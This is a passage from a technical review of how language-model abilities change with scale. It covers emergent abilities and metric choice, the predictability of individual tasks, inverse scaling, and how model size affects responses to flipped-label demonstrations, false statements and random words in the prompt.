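| 256B | 0.125 | 88.2% | 28.7% | 143 |
| 4,096B | 0.0625 | 93.9% | 53.5% | 268 |

The loss follows a power law exactly, yet the task looks impossible at 62.5M and nearly impossible at 1B. A straight line through the 1B and 16B scores predicts about 16% at 256B, little more than half the true figure. A researcher who knows that the negative logarithm of the accuracy is ten times the loss can predict better, because it follows the same power law. But the 1B score is based on about three correct answers, so it could change a lot by chance.

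On a multiple-choice test, a model usually gets a point if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. Suppose the correct option's probability rises from 20% to 30% to 40% as models grow, while the strongest wrong option stays at 35%. The score for that question is 0, 0 and then 1. The average score across questions rises gradually if they vary widely in difficulty, because their scores switch from 0 to 1 at different model sizes, but it jumps if they are equally hard, because many switch at once.

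The loss in most scaling laws is also an average over all kinds of text. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that this average differs from the loss on the answers to a particular task. A model can get better at predicting news articles without getting better at arithmetic.

### The dispute over emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued that emergent abilities, which only larger models have, could not have been predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. On a test of short sums and multiplications, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13B parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models of about 10B or less did no better than guessing, while some models of 70B to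 280B did far better. The next section covers a later claim that the ability to override a prior when demonstrations contradict it is also emergent.

A model's failure at one size can mislead researchers about larger models. The largest GPT-3, with 175B parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM, with 540B parameters, later beat chance without that change.

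Wei and colleagues expected better training data to reduce the number of parameters a model needs for a given ability, and it did. Du and colleagues note that Meta's LLaMA-13B outscored the 175B GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more tokens and better-filtered text.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that these jumps result from researchers' choice of metric. They used the same reasoning as the table above and tested it on GPT-3 models from 350M to 175B parameters. When they scored sums by exact match, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped at the largest sizes. They then scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed correcting, and the scores improved smoothly with model size. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

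Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple choice. To test whether jumps would disappear under another metric, they took tasks where the LaMDA family's multiple-choice score had jumped and switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. The jumps disappeared on those tasks, but the 92% figure doesn't mean that 92% of all the claimed jumps would.

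Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell at model sizes where the scores were still near chance. They noted that this did not let them predict the size at which the scores would rise. This limitation matters most for extrapolation, because a smooth metric helps only if researchers can convert it back into the score that readers care about. That conversion depends on how errors cluster within and across questions.

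### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them throughout training on 12 datasets. Models with equal loss had about the same score whatever their size, although the smaller ones needed more training text to reach that loss. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, two sets of exams and two of mathematics problems, all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

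For the two exams, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct option in place of accuracy, and this probability also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but they note that it can improve without the model getting better at the task. The flat probabilities are hard to reconcile with the view that all jumps come from the metric. They also mean that if a small model's loss is still above the threshold, its scores on these tasks contain almost no information about models whose loss is below it. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their data and tokenizer, so researchers can't apply it to another model family.

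Models of different sizes also learn tasks in a similar order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the points in training at which models first scored above 0.5 on each of roughly a hundred tasks. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.86. It was 0.83 between the 1B and 13B versions of OLMo 2, a fully open family from the Allen Institute for AI, but 0.72 between OLMo 2 13B and a 1.4B model from another family, Pythia. A small model's training history can suggest which skills a larger model will learn early, though it leaves out any skill the small model never learns.

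In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small networks at each of several sizes to add long numbers. They changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, then tested the networks on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes, some networks had learned to handle longer numbers and the rest had not, a split that a single run per size can't reveal. The share of successful networks grew gradually with size.

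To see how this creates jumps, suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 10%, and that the chance of success is 20% at one size and 80% at the next. The average over many runs rises from 26% to 74%. But downloadable model families usually contain only one run per size. A researcher comparing one run at each size has a 64% chance of seeing a jump from 10% to 90%, a 32% chance of seeing no change, and a 4% chance of seeing a fall from 90% to 10%.

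The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss. They also found two such groups in real language models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B to random values, then retrained 80 copies on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. Some copies scored near 0% because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. All the copies of the 1.5B model scored around or above 25%. Resetting layers of a finished model is only a substitute for training it from scratch, so we can't infer from this experiment how much luck affects a 1T model.

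*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, likewise concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all.

### Why larger models learn rare skills

If some jumps are real, we need to explain what larger models learn that smaller ones miss. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation based on the training data. The team included researchers from Goodfire, Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Anthropic.

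They start from the Chinchilla formula. Unlimited data removes the data term but leaves a small model with an extra loss of A/N^α. A larger model that splits its computing budget optimally has an extra loss of (A/N^α)(1 + α/β). It therefore gets below anything the smaller model could ever reach once it is larger by a factor of

(1 + α/β)^(1/α).

The factor is about 4 with the exponents that Huang and colleagues quote (0.46 and 0.51) and about 10 with those that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 (0.34 and 0.28). Both figures depend on the formula still holding with unlimited data, which Huang and colleagues don't assume.

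To find out which part of the data the small model misses, they analysed a simple network that learns several tasks at once and has room for only N features. They defined a feature's utility as the frequency of its task multiplied by the amount of error the feature removes, and proved that the best solution keeps the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and each task's features remove errors of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by the task's share of the data, the common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features uses them all for the common task, while one with room for five also starts to learn the rare task. If the rare task's share rises to 15%, its best feature ranks third, and a network with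 room for three can learn it.

Size also affects what a network retains between examples. When a small network trains on a batch from the rare task, it learns a little, but updates from common tasks erase this before the next rare batch arrives. A larger network soon learns all the features required for the common tasks, so updates from those tasks become weak and what it learns about the rare task can accumulate.

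Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models of 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two invented tasks, a comparison and a form of modular addition. Each task used 100 randomly chosen tokens as its symbols, so the models couldn't have learned it from the rest of the text. The examples appeared at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks at the lower rates, and they also solved examples they had not seen in training. Putting 100 examples in one batch out of every 100 produced a higher loss on the task than putting one example in every batch, although the total was the same.

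The experiment supports the explanation well at these sizes, but the largest model had only 4B parameters and the tasks were much simpler than most benchmark questions. If the explanation also holds for larger models, a skill's threshold depends on how often the skill appears in the developer's data. An 8B model that fails may have seen too few examples, and the developer could fix this by adding examples instead of parameters. Thresholds would also be hard to predict, because it is difficult to count how often a natural skill occurs in trillions of tokens, even when the data is public.

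### How many tasks follow a simple curve

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) found in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* that loss predicts the average score over many tasks, and left predicting individual tasks to future work. The average is easier to predict because the tasks' deviations from their trends partly cancel. If ten tasks each deviate by 6 points in unrelated directions, the average deviates by about 2 points.

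Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the same results and examined each of the 46 tasks separately. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a curve of the form

y = a·e^(cx) + b,

where y is the score and x measures how well the model predicts held-out text. This amounts to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They gave no numerical cut-off for "close". By this standard 18 tasks, or 39%, were predictable. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or followed an S-curve.

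The 39% figure describes one set of models and tests. The 46 tasks are not a random sample of all tasks, and even if they were, the standard error would be about 7 points. Some of the irregular trends may also come from how the researchers ran the tests. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the models of Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in those that Magnusson and colleagues trained for *DataDecide*. The two teams used different numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the *DataDecide* models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range.

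The text used to measure loss can change which training dataset seems to produce earlier improvement on a task. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner than the C4 models when they measured loss on C4, but later when they measured it on computer code. Researchers therefore have to check the trend on a task, with the same prompts and answer format, before extrapolating scores on it.

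Other methods predict the score from a quantity more closely related to it than model size. Bhagia and colleagues' model ladder (2024) uses small models to predict a larger model's loss on the task's own answers, then converts this loss into accuracy. Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws (2024) predict scores from hidden ability factors, which are inferred from the benchmark scores of published models. Both methods need some models that already score above chance to learn how these quantities relate to the score.

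In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast task scores instead of using a fixed formula. They trained it on 144 public training runs of models from 90M to 1B parameters. The network takes a model's scores from the first 20% of a training run, and the probabilities the model assigns to individual tokens, and forecasts the scores for the rest of the run. Across 66 tasks, the forecasts were off by 1.99 points on average, compared with 3.56 for S-curves fitted to each task, even though Hu and colleagues gave the S-curves the true future loss. The S-curves' error was about four times as large on model families outside the fitted data as on new runs of models in that data.

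Scores on some tasks remained hard to forecast. The network's average error was 0.5 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, but 5.3 on BoolQ, where always guessing the average training score gives an error of 7.0. The method also needs the first fifth of the larger model's training run, so it can't forecast a model's scores before its training starts.

### Trends that reverse

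A score can also rise or fall steadily over the measured sizes and then reverse direction in larger models. In 2022, McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and selected 11 tasks. In 2023, Wei, Kim and colleagues tested larger models on these tasks, going up to the 540B PaLM. Only four of the tasks still showed scores getting worse with size, while six showed a U-shaped trend, in which scores fell and then recovered.

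Questions that contain a "not" show how a U-shape can arise. Suppose each question has two options, a model knows the answer to the version without "not" with probability k, and it notices the "not" with probability n. Its score is

nk + (1 − n)(1 − k).

A small model that answers at chance (k = 0.5) scores 50%. A larger one that is more accurate on the underlying questions but usually answers as if the negation were absent (k = 0.8, n = 0.1) scores 26%. The largest, which is accurate on the underlying questions and usually accounts for the negation (k = 0.95, n = 0.9), scores 86%. A researcher who tested only the first two would extrapolate that larger models score even lower.

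Differences between random seeds can produce the same shape. When Zhao and colleagues trained networks on a counting task, the average score fell over some ranges of size because a smaller share of runs succeeded. The average among successful runs did not fall.

A test can also favour one model family over another. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, using questions selected because GPT-3 models tended to get them wrong. According to Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, while DeepMind's Gopher family rose more than 20 points above chance at 280B parameters. A forecast from smaller Gopher models, or from GPT-3, would have missed that rise.

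### Ontology tasks from 0.8B to 122B

*When Does Bigger Help?* (Babaei Giglou, Auer and D'Souza, 2026) tested recent models on building ontologies, which are formal lists of a field's concepts and the relations between them. Each model received the same instructions and the same ten retrieved candidates per question. In one task, term typing, the model assigns a term to a class. In another, taxonomy discovery, it decides whether one class is a kind of another. The scores below are F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the correct answers (recall) and most of the answers it gives are correct (precision).

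| Model | Taxonomy discovery, emotions | Term typing, materials science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 9.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.1 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 15.2 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B (3B active) | 19.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3.5 122B (10B active) | 24.4 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 42.0 | 76.2 |

A straight line fitted to the four smallest models' taxonomy scores against the logarithm of model size predicts 9.1 at 27B, but the actual score was 15.2. At 122B, the line predicts 9.2, and the actual score was 24.4. This looks like emergence, but the metric, F1, may be part of the cause. The three smallest models had identical precision (4.84%) and recall (61.82%), which suggests that they accepted nearly every candidate. If larger models gradually get better at telling right candidates from wrong ones, F1 won't change until they begin to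 reject some. The probabilities behind the yes-or-no answers might have shown this improvement at smaller sizes, but the study reports only the final scores.

The trend is less clear for mixture-of-experts models. The 122B model was the best open one at taxonomy discovery, but on term typing it did worse than the dense 27B model, which activates nearly three times as many parameters. Neither total nor active parameter count correctly predicts the models' ranking on both tasks. Model version can matter as much as size. Qwen3.6 27B, a later release of the same size, scored 36.6 on the materials terms, 21.5 points less than its predecessor.

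Some of these tests are very small. The materials test had 29 terms, and the emotion ontology had only 19 for term typing. On those 19, GPT-5.5 scored 71.8 and the best open model 50.0, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer closed model, scored 10.0 because it typed only one term correctly. Small tests can also make a larger model falsely appear worse than a smaller one. When the models identified other relations between materials concepts, F1 fell from 6.9 at 2B to 6.4 at 4B before reaching 12.2 at 27B. The drop corresponds to finding eight of the eleven correct relations instead of nine.

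### Long procedures without written reasoning

Some limits on what models can do barely change with total size. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a simple procedure models can carry out in a single reply, where each step means looking up a value and combining it with the previous result. The models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B, the 670B DeepSeek-V3 and the 1T Kimi K2 all failed when a reply required more than six steps.

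The largest of these models, Kimi K2, has 38 times as many total parameters as the smallest. But it activates only 32B parameters per token, the same number as Qwen3 32B, so the comparison provides little evidence about how a dense 1T model would behave. Depth may matter more than the total or active parameter count. Wei and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the number of layers a task needs might grow at least in proportion to its number of consecutive steps, because each layer can build only on the results of earlier ones.

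Written reasoning lets a model use its own earlier tokens as intermediate results, and it greatly increased the number of steps the models could complete. A researcher who compares a 32B model answering directly with a 1T model writing out its reasoning could therefore mistake the effect of the reasoning for an effect of size.

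## How model size changes the effect of misleading examples and text in the prompt

Researchers sometimes put wrong information into a prompt, such as demonstrations with the wrong labels or a false statement before a question, to test how far a model follows the prompt over what it learned in training. The effect of model size depends on the kind of wrong information. Larger models tend to follow wrongly labelled demonstrations more than smaller ones do, but a single false statement sways them less.

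### The flipped-label test

A common version of the test uses film reviews. The demonstrations label every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive". The model then labels new reviews, and the researcher scores its answers against the true labels. A model that relies on what it learned in training still gets most reviews right, so accuracy below 50% shows that the model has followed the flipped labels.

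Suppose a model judges a review correctly with probability c and, independently, applies the flipped rule with probability f. Its accuracy is

c(1 − f) + (1 − c)f.

If c is 0.9, the model scores 90% when it never flips its answer, 50% when it flips half of them and 10% when it flips them all. If the model can't do the task at all, c is 0.5 and it scores 50% whatever f is. A score of 50% can therefore come from a model that follows the demonstrations half the time or from one that is guessing.

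The best-known result comes from *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* by Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023). They tested five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM (PaLM with further training on instructions). They used 16 demonstrations per class in each prompt and 100 test items per dataset. The InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% with correct demonstrations and 22.5% with every label flipped. By the formula above, the second score means that it applied the flipped rule about 84% of the time. PaLM's lowest score with flipped labels was 31%. Smaller models stayed near or above 50%, so the researchers called the ability to override a prior emergent.

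The drop is far too large to be chance, since an average over six datasets of 100 items has a standard error of about two points. The evidence that model size caused it is weaker than a test of five model families would suggest, because OpenAI had not published the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models and the researchers could only assume their order from small to large. PaLM gives the cleanest comparison because its 8B, 62B and 540B versions had the same training data and method.

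When the labels were flipped, the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model (175B parameters) fell only to chance. Jerry Wei and colleagues classed the model as "small" because it behaved like the smaller models, so the claim that small models can't override their priors is partly true by definition. On two of the datasets, it did no better than chance even with correct labels, so those results can't show whether it followed flipped ones.

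Instruction tuning also mattered. No Flan-PaLM model, including the 540B version, fell clearly below chance, but text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, had the largest drop reported. The task mattered too, since even small models followed the flipped labels on Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective. The researchers could not explain why.

### Labels with no relation to the task

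In a second test, Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar". These words are unrelated to either kind of review, so a model has to learn the connection from the demonstrations. The change reduced accuracy much more in small models than in large ones. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the 8B and 62B PaLM models scored about as well as guessing with eight demonstrations per class, while the 540B model scored well above it. A researcher who had only the two smaller models would have wrongly concluded that PaLM can't learn this task from unrelated labels. On easier tasks, including sentiment, even small models beat guessing with only a few demonstrations.

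A model can fail the flipped-label test without failing the foo/bar test. On film reviews, the mid-sized InstructGPT model text-curie-001 scored 74 points higher with foo/bar labels than with flipped ones. Instruction tuning can improve one result and worsen the other. Flan-PaLM 8B beat PaLM 8B by 9.6 points on average with foo/bar labels but was worse at following flipped ones.

A third experiment suggests that the Codex models differed in more than size. The models had to classify lists of numbers labelled by an unstated linear rule. The largest Codex model could do this for lists of up to 64 numbers, while the smaller ones fell to chance at about 16. The three PaLM models did about equally well, even though the largest was 68 times the size of the smallest. Jerry Wei and colleagues inferred that an unknown factor set the largest Codex model apart. That factor could also have contributed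 to its flipped-label results.

Open models as small as 7B can learn unfamiliar labels from examples in the prompt. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, built a dataset from private messages between two of the authors, which could not have been in any training data, and asked models who had written each message. All the Llama 2 models, from 7B to 70B, did better than guessing, and the larger ones did best.

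### An override rate that can only be zero

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) ran the flipped-label test on eight open models of 1B to 12B parameters, using eight classification tasks and one to eight demonstrations per prompt. The main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero for every model and task. The paper concludes that a few examples in a prompt can't override the meaning of labels in models of this size.

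The formula defines the rate as the share of predictions for which

prediction = true label and prediction = flipped label.

But flipping always replaces the true label with a different one, so no prediction can match both. The rate is therefore zero for a model of any size, even one that follows the flipped demonstrations perfectly, and can't be used to measure the effect of model size. The paper describes the rate as correctness under the flipped labels, but that is a different quantity, which it reports separately as "prompt alignment". For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on film reviews, prompt alignment is 52.6%.

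The accuracies are more informative. The table gives results with eight demonstrations on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The last column gives f as estimated from the formula above, where c is each model's accuracy with correct demonstrations.

| Model | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Estimated share flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 37.4% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 92.5% | 47.4% | 53% |
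| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 90.7% | 55.8% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 91.8% | 60.9% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 52.1% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2% | 66.9% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 81.6% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1% | 63.0% | 35% |

The base Llama model followed the flipped labels more often than not. Its accuracy also fell below 50% on longer film reviews (41.1%) and hate speech (34.6%), so an 8B model can override its prior on some tasks. Size had no steady effect across the three Gemma models. On four of the five two-class tasks, the 4B model was more accurate under flipped labels than both the 1B and 12B models.

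These conditions made flipping harder than in the 2023 study. Krishna Kumar used at most eight demonstrations, compared with 32 for a two-class task in 2023, and six of the eight models were instruction-tuned. Each prompt also opened with an instruction to classify the sentiment, so the flipped demonstrations contradicted the instruction as well as the model's prior. The base Llama model's accuracy was still falling steeply at the eight-demonstration maximum, from 66.4% with four to 37.4% with eight. Flipped labels may need more examples than other tasks do. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that the model it tested needed substantially more demonstrations to flip labels for financial news than to adopt a persona.

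### Open models from 1B to 70B

Kossen and colleagues avoided the problem of too few demonstrations by testing every number from zero up to as many as the prompt could hold. They used Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models with 7B to 70B parameters. They scored answers against the flipped labels, so high accuracy means that a model followed the demonstrations. Accuracy rose well above chance across models and tasks, except on tasks that a model couldn't do even with correct labels. They state that this contradicts the 2023 claim that small models don't change their predictions.

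They also measured entropy, which is how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible labels. A confident model has low entropy. Entropy stayed higher with flipped labels than with correct ones, and the gap levelled off instead of closing as they added demonstrations. Telling the models in the prompt that the labels were flipped helped at first but made no difference later. A prior can therefore still affect a model's confidence after most of its answers have changed.

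This gap doesn't follow a simple trend with model size that could be extrapolated. Between Llama 2 7B and 70B, it shrank from 0.52 to 0.17 on film reviews, but grew from 0.10 to 0.26 on hate speech and from 0.75 to 1.00 on news topics. Some of the growth may be because the larger model is more confident when the labels are correct, which leaves more room for a gap.

A finding about random labels more clearly failed to carry over to larger models. In 2022, Min and colleagues reported that replacing the labels in demonstrations with random ones barely reduced accuracy, which suggested that models ignore the labels. Only one of their models had more than 20B parameters, and they used 16 demonstrations. When Kossen and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to the maximum number of demonstrations, random labels lowered the probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to the correct labels on all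 nine tasks. The drop was close to zero for the 7B model on several of the harder tasks, where it had barely beaten guessing to begin with.

Two later studies seem to conflict on whether small models learn flipped labels. In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested Llama models of 3B to 70B parameters on five two-class tasks, with 16 demonstrations and 1,000 test prompts per task. As the share of flipped labels rose, the small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and seldom fell below chance, while the large models' accuracy dropped sharply. This held for both base and chat models, though base models were affected more. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) found that all seven of their models, each with only 1B to 1.5B parameters, learned flipped labels to some extent.

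Different scoring methods may explain much of this disagreement. Wang, Tse and Zhu report each model's gain over its score without demonstrations. A model that rises from 30% to 50% against the flipped labels has gained 20 points, but it has only stopped following its prior and has not started following the new rule. On the 2023 test, the same model would score 50% and count as unable to override its prior.

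### Two influences on the same answer

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured the change on a continuous scale in four base models from one family, Alibaba's Qwen3. They gave each model the same 384 prompts, with 12 demonstrations per prompt. Their measure, the margin, is the natural logarithm of the probability of the label that the demonstrations support, minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the other label. A margin of zero means that the model gives both labels the same probability.

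If R is the part of the margin due to the demonstrations and P the part due to what the label words mean, then

margin with natural labels = R + P

margin with flipped labels = R − P.

Half the sum of the two margins gives R, and half the difference gives P.

| Qwen3 base model | Natural labels | Flipped labels | Demonstrations (R) | Word meaning (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
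| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The prior and the demonstrations both had more influence in larger models, but the demonstrations' influence grew faster, so a larger model can have a stronger prior and still be more likely to override it. The change was gradual, and most of it would not show up in accuracy, because an answer changes only when its margin crosses zero, and the average flipped-label margin was close to zero in the three smaller models. At 8B, a margin of 1.05 makes the label supported by the demonstrations about 2.9 times as likely as the other.

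If R and P both rise linearly with the logarithm of model size, extending the lines through the 0.6B and 8B models to 1T gives 9.2 and 6.1, a flipped-label margin of 3.1. If both follow power laws through the same two models, they reach about 43 and 17, a margin of about 27. In both forecasts, the 1T model follows the flipped labels, but the margins differ almost ninefold. The data therefore support a forecast of the direction much better than one of the size of the margin, and even the direction is extrapolated across a 125-fold increase in model size from a 13-fold range.

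Post-training changed the balance less here than in Flan-PaLM. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B, R was 7.30 and P was 6.75, both about 2.5 times their base-model values. The flipped-label margin was 0.55, slightly higher than the base model's 0.35. Findings about how instruction tuning affects flipped labels may therefore not carry over from one model family to another, even at a similar size.

### A theory of why size matters

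Shi and colleagues proposed that a small model keeps only the most important features of its input, while a larger one also uses less important features and picks up more noise with them. They proved this for a very simple network, with a single layer of attention, that learns to predict numbers from examples in its prompt. In place of model size, they varied r, the number of features the network can use. If it was trained on long prompts, its average squared error on a new one is approximately

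U + [(r + 1)S + rU + rσ²] / M.

S is the strength of the useful signal in the features the network covers, U is the strength of the signal it misses, σ² is the amount of random error in the labels, and M is the number of demonstrations. A larger network can reduce U, but it also increases the terms multiplied by r.

As an invented example, let S be 1, U be 0 and M be 16. With perfect labels, a network with four features has an error of 0.31 and one with eight has an error of 0.56. If σ² rises to 1, the errors rise to 0.56 and 1.06, so noisy labels add twice as much error to the larger network. With ten times as many demonstrations, all four errors would be a tenth as large.

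The theory fits the finding that a few wrong labels harm large models more, but it doesn't explain the flipped-label test. Flipping every label adds no noise, because the labels still follow a consistent rule. The network's prediction is a weighted sum of the labels in its prompt, so reversing the sign of every label reverses the prediction, whatever the value of r. A small network in this theory would therefore flip its answers as readily as a large one. The theory leaves out the prior for particular labels that makes small language models less likely to flip their answers, because the network's training tasks favour neither a rule nor its opposite.

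Shi and colleagues also added an irrelevant sentence to film reviews in 100 prompts and measured attention between the labels and each part of the text. Llama 2 13B attended mainly to the review, whereas Llama 2 70B attended to both the review and the added sentence. This is consistent with their idea that larger models take in more of the prompt, but two models are too few to show a trend.

### False statements and random words

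Text in a prompt can affect an answer even when it isn't a demonstration. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes contextual entrainment, in which a token becomes more likely simply because it appeared earlier in the prompt. The size of the effect depends on what the text means.

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how entrainment changes with size. They gave base models unfinished factual sentences, such as "The capital of Germany is", and put one of four kinds of text in front:

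- a false statement on the same subject ("The capital of Germany is Munich")
- a true statement about a related subject ("The capital of France is Paris")
- an irrelevant true statement ("Dolphins are mammals")
- a random word ("Telescope")

Each text contains a distractor, a wrong answer such as "Munich" or "Telescope". The researchers recorded how much the text raised the distractor's logit, the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. They fitted a power law with exponent b to seven Cerebras-GPT models from 111M to 13B parameters and to six Pythia models from 410M to 12B. The middle columns of the table show this rise in logit for four of the Cerebras-GPT models.

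| Added text | 111M | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | b, Cerebras-GPT | b, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 9.69 | 2.46 | 2.77 | 2.30 | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Related statement | 7.06 | 4.54 | 4.27 | 3.90 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Irrelevant statement | 3.02 | 4.67 | 4.50 | 4.61 | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.76 | 1.93 | 1.97 | +0.22 | +0.16 |

As models got larger, false and related statements had less effect, while irrelevant statements and random words had more. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models copy from the prompt more strongly but are also better at rejecting text that conflicts with what they know. A random word doesn't conflict with anything, so only the stronger copying affects how the model responds to it. The researchers measured the models' outputs and not their internal workings, so this explanation remains untested.

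Larger models followed flipped labels more, but false statements affected them less. These results are compatible because the two prompts provide very different evidence. Thirty-two demonstrations with consistently flipped labels show the model a rule that it is apparently meant to use, whereas one false sentence about Munich is more likely to be a mistake. An 8B model's response to one kind of misleading prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a larger model would respond to the other.

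Copying random words more also doesn't mean that a model gives more wrong answers. Only the differences between logits matter, so the correct answer's lead over the distractor is a better guide to what the model will say. After a random word, this lead grew from 5.5 at 111M to 8.2 at 13B, because the larger models favoured the correct answer more strongly to begin with. After a false statement, the correct answer trailed by 5.5 at 111M but led by 1.0 at 13B. By this measure, the 13B Cerebras-GPT model handled both better than the 111M model.

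### Extending entrainment to 1T

If the power law holds, a forecast for 1T takes the value measured at 13B and multiplies it by (1,000/13)^b. For false statements,

2.30 × 76.9^(−0.33) = 0.55,

and for random words,

1.97 × 76.9^0.217 = 5.1.

The 95% confidence intervals for b give ranges of 0.34 to 0.87 and 3.6 to 7.2. The same calculation from the largest Pythia model gives estimates of 0.66 and 5.5. If a token's logit rises by 5.1, its odds against a token with an unchanged logit are multiplied by about 160, compared with 7 for the rise measured at 13B.

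These ranges include only the uncertainty about b, and the Cerebras-GPT measurements are a reason to doubt the law itself. Most of the change happened in the smaller models. From 2.7B to 13B, the effect of false statements went from 2.46 to 2.77 and then to 2.30, while the effect of random words rose only from 1.76 to 1.97. Using the slope between 2.7B and 13B, the forecasts for 1T would be 1.9 for false statements and 2.7 for random words, both well outside the ranges above. Pythia doesn't show this flattening, so the cause may be how one family was built, but we can't assume either pattern when forecasting for a 1T model from a third family.

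The models also date from 2023 and differ from current ones in more than size. Cerebras-GPT 13B was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, while Llama 3.1 8B was trained on nearly 2,000. Both older families are dense base models, while people mostly use larger models in post-trained form, and the largest open models are mixtures of experts. Kukreja and colleagues warn that other forms of attention may change the trends, and this warning applies to Kimi K3, which uses linear attention in most of its layers.

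*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) supports part of the pattern in larger models. Liu and Chu compared several sizes of Llama 2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, up to 72B, and measured how much a sentence's average log-probability per token rises when it has already appeared in the prompt. This rise was smaller in larger models. The prompt's effect on responses that did not repeat the sentence increased with size, but that measure also includes shifts that make a correct answer more likely.

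Part of the fall in entrainment could come from how it is measured. A log-probability can't exceed zero, and larger models usually predict ordinary sentences better even when they haven't seen them. Suppose two models both reach −0.1 per token after seeing a sentence, but start from −4 and −3. The measured rise is 3.9 for the first and 2.9 for the second, although both end up equally likely to repeat the sentence. Liu and Chu also used only meaningful sentences as context, so their results can't show whether copying of random words keeps increasing above 13B.

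## How gains from more examples in the prompt are predicted

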